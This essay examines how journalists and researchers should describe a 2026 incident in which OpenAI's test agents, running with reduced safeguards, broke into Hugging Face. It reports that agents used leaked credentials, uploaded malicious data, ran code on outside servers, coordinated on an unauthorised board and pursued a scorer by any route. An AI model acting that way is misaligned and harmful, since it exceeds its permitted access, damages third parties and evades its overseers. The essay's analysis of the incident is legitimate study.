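Three days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Forlini wrote in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) that the models had "autonomously decided to hack another company". Experts quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) disagree about that description. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, says the system "followed specific instructions". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, says it did the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell".

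Cools and Shea-Blymyer may be talking about different parts of the claim, so it helps to separate those parts before weighing the evidence, rather than print both quotations and let readers pick one. A short version of the claim is "AI agents decided to attack a company".

### Splitting the claim

The term "AI agents" is too broad for the roughly 700 agent systems that took part, because nearly all of them ran on one unreleased research model. We can learn little from their behaviour about Claude or Gemini, or about ChatGPT with its usual safeguards.

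The word "attack" is the least disputed part. The agents used login details they had found online, uploaded malicious datasets and ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face reported an intrusion by AI agents before it knew whose they were. It says it shut them out on July 13, and Wijk and colleagues found the same in the agents' transcripts.

"Decided" could mean at least four things:

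- *The agents selected the target without a person telling them to.* The evidence for this is strong. Their instructions named one weakness in one program, and Hugging Face had nothing to do with it.
- *They acted on beliefs and desires.* This is the disputed part, and the agents' false belief about the scorer is the best evidence for it.
- *They chose their own ultimate goal.* They probably didn't. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to pursue "advanced exploitation". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor whom Fortune (2026) interviewed, says they never deviated from the goal OpenAI had set, but followed it in an unexpected way.
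- *They are responsible for what they did.* Showing that they selected the target would not establish this.

Cools is right that people switched off the safeguards, and Shea-Blymyer is right that nobody sent the agents to Hugging Face. Cools goes too far in saying that the system followed specific instructions, because the agents disobeyed the most specific instruction they had.

The word "rogue" needs the same treatment. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits if it means going far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than developing malicious goals. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that Samuel Hammond reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The July agents were rogue in Hobbhahn's sense but not in Hammond's, so the two men may still agree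 on the facts.

The claim also leaves out how often agents did this. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and if the number was 20,000, about 3.5% joined the attack. Of the 1,200 that used the message board, 58% joined, as did more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. The 3.5% figure understates the tendency, because most agents never found the board and so had no chance to join, while agents that stay for hours on a board full of cheating are not typical, so the 90% figure overstates it. A writer who gives any of these percentages should say which group of agents it describes.

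With these corrections, the claim might become: "During a test with reduced safeguards, most of the OpenAI agents that had found an unauthorised message board joined a break-in at Hugging Face, although no person had told them to." Good evidence supports every part of this version.

### How far should a finding move us?

The longer sentence says nothing about whether the agents were pursuing a goal. To weigh the evidence on that, a writer needs a rival explanation, such as pattern completion, and a likelihood ratio for each finding. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

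new odds = old odds × P(finding, if the system tracks a goal) / P(finding, if it completes patterns)

Suppose we start with even odds that a system tracks a goal. If it completes a long task, and we judge that result to be 3 times as probable if it tracks a goal as if it doesn't, the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. If instead someone changes the goal halfway through and the system succeeds at the new one, we might judge that result to be 10 times as probable, and the even odds become 10 to 1, or 91%. The second result is stronger evidence because a system that only produced the usual next step would probably have carried on towards the old goal.

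The ratios of 3 and 10 are illustrations, since nobody has measured them. Choosing a number is still useful because it makes a writer ask what the rival explanation would have predicted. It also shows how two honest people can give a finding the same weight and still disagree. A sceptic who starts at odds of 1 to 20 and accepts the same ratio of 10 as the person who reached 91% ends at 1 to 2, or 33%.

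In the Hugging Face case, agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. We might judge this 4 times as probable if they were after a passing score as if they were acting out a story about hackers. But one agent dropped its objection to harming real infrastructure when another posted "GO", which we might judge only half as probable if it was after a score. If we can multiply these two ratios, even odds become 2 to 1 in favor of the score explanation. A writer who leaves out the "GO" will leave readers at 4 to 1 instead, or at 1 to 2 if the check is left out.

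Some findings have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, meaning they are equally probable under both of the views being compared. For example, people who disagree about whether an agent must be alive still expect the same behaviour from the same software, so no transcript is evidence for either view.

### When findings can't be multiplied

If a system completes a long task and also succeeds after a change of goal, a writer can multiply 3 by 10 to get odds of 30 to 1, or 97%, only if the two results are independent under each hypothesis, and often they aren't.

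Suppose a system that tracks goals always completes a certain kind of long task. A system that completes patterns succeeds only if its training covered that kind of task, and the chance that it did is one in three. One success is therefore 3 times as probable if the system tracks goals. A second success at the same kind of task adds no evidence, because any pattern-completing system that passed the first would pass the second too. The correct odds after ten successes are still 3 to 1, but someone who multiplied by 3 for each success would report 59,049 to 1.

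Results from the same model all depend on its training, and results from the same test share its flaws, including any leaked answers. Results from the same laboratory share its harness, its scoring methods and the people who choose what to publish. A success by a different model, on a different kind of job, in another laboratory is therefore much stronger evidence than another success with the same model, test and laboratory.

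Much of the July evidence is connected in this way. The 700 attackers mostly shared one set of weights and read one another's messages. An AI system labelled 97 of 100 attackers as interested in the scorer, and if it tended to read too much into remarks about scoring, it could have made the same mistake in all 97 cases. Early news stories aren't independent confirmation either, because they relied heavily on the same OpenAI announcement.

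Separate records are more useful. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and searched the agents' transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although the transcripts had gaps and recorded only a little over 90% of it. The board and the transcripts came from different systems, so an error in either would not easily explain the match. The match is better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it.

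### Four ways to get it wrong

One result doesn't settle a general question, because a success can be the best of many attempts and a failure can be the fault of the test. One of the July agents refused to join because the activity was malicious, but that doesn't show that the model had reliable scruples, nor does the case of the agent that gave way to "GO" show that it had none.

Results also go out of date. In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but by November GPT-6.2 scored 100%, so the March scores no longer show that AI can't learn an unfamiliar game. Reports of failure usually go out of date sooner than reports of success, because new models tend to keep their predecessors' abilities. Misbehaviour can become rarer or more common with new training, so a writer should give the model and the date along with the result.

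Explanations of an event can also become outdated. In July, Shea-Blymyer said the agent had gone to "the teacher's house" to steal the answer key. By late August, after reading transcripts, the investigators thought most of the attackers were trying to learn about the scorer.

Taking a model's statements about itself as testimony is also a mistake. *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, a newsletter essay, criticises a *Wall Street Journal* alert that said ChatGPT had "admitted to fueling a man's delusions". The man's mother had typed "please self-report what went wrong". A model trained to follow instructions would probably produce a confession in reply whether or not its earlier answers had done any harm, so the confession is hardly evidence. The earlier conversation, in which the chatbot told the man he was fine when he was showing signs of distress, is much better evidence.

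The essay also objects to an NBC headline in which the chatbot Grok "issues apology" for antisemitic posts, because xAI, the company that runs Grok, had posted the statement.

Finally, people change the standard after a system has met it. Someone might say that learning new games as efficiently as a person would show real adaptability, then decide that games prove nothing once a system does it. Changing one's mind about a test is reasonable if the test has a flaw, but then earlier failures on that test must also count for less. Enthusiasts can make a similar mistake if they treat an agent's refusal as evidence of values and its compliance as evidence of goals, because then no result could count against agency. The best precaution is to write down, before looking at the results, which result would change one's mind.

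In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Emily Bender, who co-wrote the stochastic parrot paper, and Nanna Inie avoid this inconsistency by holding that even flawless execution of a task we associate with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. That is a coherent way to use the word "intelligent", but a writer who adopts it can't then cite failed tests as evidence that a system lacks intelligence, since passing them would have made no difference.

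### Who gains from the claim?

OpenAI's account of the attack described an embarrassing failure, but it also described extraordinarily capable models. Klonick (2026), a law professor, writes in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, "The apology doubles as an advertisement", and points out that OpenAI was about to sell shares to the public. Klonick doesn't think OpenAI staged the attack. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute adds that talk of autonomous models helps the company by making its products look unstoppable and by excusing it from blame.

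In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton accepts that OpenAI might benefit from looking powerful, but thinks the danger of an uncontrollable model that could break into more companies probably outweighs that benefit. Newton discloses being engaged to someone who works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

Critics and safety groups also have commitments. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that wants an international ban on superintelligent AI, said the attack showed the need for one. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which promotes open models, said the attack had strengthened his belief in them. One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot. METR needs companies to keep giving it access. Khlaaf works for an institute that campaigns against the power of large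 technology companies.

A speaker's interests matter because they affect how likely the speaker is to make a claim if it is false. Suppose a company would call its new model powerful 95% of the time if it were, and 80% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the announcement barely changes the odds that the model is powerful. The same is true of a campaigner who would call almost any incident a warning. But the ratio doesn't fall below 1, so a speaker's interest in making a claim isn't evidence that the claim is false. A statement deserves extra weight when the speaker had an interest in keeping quiet. For example, OpenAI had little to gain by inventing its admission that training had reinforced complicated cheating.

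Other people can check a published measurement, so its credibility depends less on the speaker's honesty. OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the ExploitGym test. OpenAI had a motive to blame the test, and it asked the outside investigators to consider whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified weakness. OpenAI's 198 tasks are only 22% of the total, so it doesn't seem to have exaggerated. The two figures probably differ because a model can sometimes find the right flag by a route that the test doesn't allow.

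Someone who distrusts OpenAI's number has to find a mistake in the count or produce a better one. The company's stake in the result is still a good guide to where to look for problems, especially in what it chose not to count.

The investigators' report needs similar care because OpenAI had the right to redact it and commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. One reader, in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, concluded that nobody could call the report independent "in any sense". That may be a fair complaint about the word, but it doesn't show that any finding is false. Pressure from OpenAI would have made the report too lenient, so its damaging findings remain nearly as credible, but its failure to find anything worse is weaker evidence that nothing worse happened.

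### Three ways to write the headline

After weighing the evidence, writers still have to choose their words. The strictest policy is to replace human terms with descriptions of what people use the software to do. The Associated Press gives similar advice, but *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) goes further and supplies the replacements. "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT", "goal" becomes "success condition", and "AI agent" becomes "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". Bender and Inie admit that some of these are clunky.

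Their argument dates back to at least 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that a programmer who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs proving. He advised calling it "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that it understands anything. That is good advice for a researcher naming a new program. "The students used ChatGPT" is also an improvement, because it is accurate about who did the work.

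The rewrites work less well for the July attack, where no person was using the agents to break into Hugging Face. The phrase "success condition" also leaves out the most revealing fact about the attack. The agents already had the flag that would have met the test's real success condition, but they carried on in order to meet one they had wrongly attributed to the scorer. A writer can say this without the word "goal", but only by describing at length what the word means. Bender and Inie's term for AI agents also isn't neutral, since they count its unpleasant acronym as an advantage.

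Another policy is to use ordinary verbs such as "try" and "want" wherever they help readers predict what a system will do. Oli Buckley does this in Live Science, comparing the agents to a dog sent to fetch a ball while the garden gate is open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there. The comparison attributes a goal without malice, and readers can use it to predict what the agents will do.

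Predictions like this can also turn out wrong, which is another advantage. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos says that models pursue their assigned goal by any means available unless trained otherwise. Some of the July agents kept hacking but ruled out emailing a real person under false pretences, so either "any means" is too strong or they learned that exception in training.

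The third policy is to attribute the verb to a source. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) did this on the day of the announcement, which was sensible when the company was almost the only source. But writers tend to drop the attribution as a story ages. Three days later, Forlini wrote without attribution that the models had "autonomously decided" to hack, although no outside investigator had yet seen the transcripts.

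"AI agents decided to attack a company" comes out differently under each policy.

| Policy | Headline | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | OpenAI Ran a Hacking Test That Breached Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. A reader might think the company had, or that a program had simply malfunctioned. |
| Plain intentional verbs | OpenAI's Agents Hacked Hugging Face to Pass a Test | OpenAI had reduced the safeguards. The headline also hides the dispute over whether the agents literally had a purpose. |
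| Attributed | OpenAI Says Its Agents Hacked Hugging Face on Their Own | Readers learn the company's version but not whether anyone else has checked it. |

The second is the best to build on for this story because it explains the most in the fewest words and has room for the company's part: "OpenAI Relaxed Safeguards, and Its Agents Hacked Hugging Face to Pass a Test". It doesn't need "decided", which does little except suggest free choice. The article can explain in a sentence why people disagree about the agents' purpose.

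### Which mistake costs more?

People who credit a system with too much agency may trust it too much. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) cites studies that link seeing AI as human-like with misplaced trust and inflated expectations. Hou and colleagues found that human terms in an article hardly changed readers' opinions. The two findings are compatible, because a few verbs may not be enough to make anyone see a system as human-like. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that such language in policy can also shift attention away from developers and the organisations that use their systems.

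A mistaken description of an incident can lead to a law that addresses the wrong problem. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to shut their systems down. One of them, Ted Lieu, said that powerful AI systems "can go rogue". Klonick objects that a kill switch is meant for a machine that is too powerful, whereas in this attack the company had disabled its own safeguards. Most existing and proposed rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing. Klonick would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, and liability for harm to outsiders, and warns that a bad rule is hard to replace once companies have built their procedures around it.

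People who credit a system with too little agency may fail to guard against it. Newton heard from readers who thought there was nothing to worry about because agents have no agency. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, finds a subtler version of this in Buckley's remark that the models hadn't gone rogue because they had no agenda of their own. But a system can be dangerous without going rogue in that sense. The philosophers' imaginary paperclip maximiser wrecks the world to make as many paperclips as possible, which is the objective that people gave it.

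OpenAI's response in early July shows how this can happen. Agents had been using an earlier message board since May, and on July 4 their activity crashed the software service that hosted it. The security team blocked one route to administrator access, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. The leaders in charge didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. The company restarted its tests on July 7, and by the next day the agents had a new board. The repair would have been reasonable for a software fault, but someone who had asked what the agents were trying to get would have expected them to look for another way to get it.

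An engineer doesn't have to settle whether a language model is an agent before taking precautions. If a precaution costs £1,000 and a break-in would cost £100,000, the precaution is worth buying as long as it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than one percentage point. But a small chance that the system is responsible for a break-in is no reason to excuse the company that ran it. An engineer can therefore reasonably restrict a system on the assumption that it may pursue goals, yet refuse to blame it if it escapes those restrictions.

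Klonick concludes that the models escaped because someone left the door open, and that Congress should regulate the door. But an inspector needs some idea of what the agents might do. An inspector who thought of them as ordinary software might pass OpenAI's system after checking that the hole they used last time was closed, while one who expected them to keep looking for a way out would test the rest of the system too.
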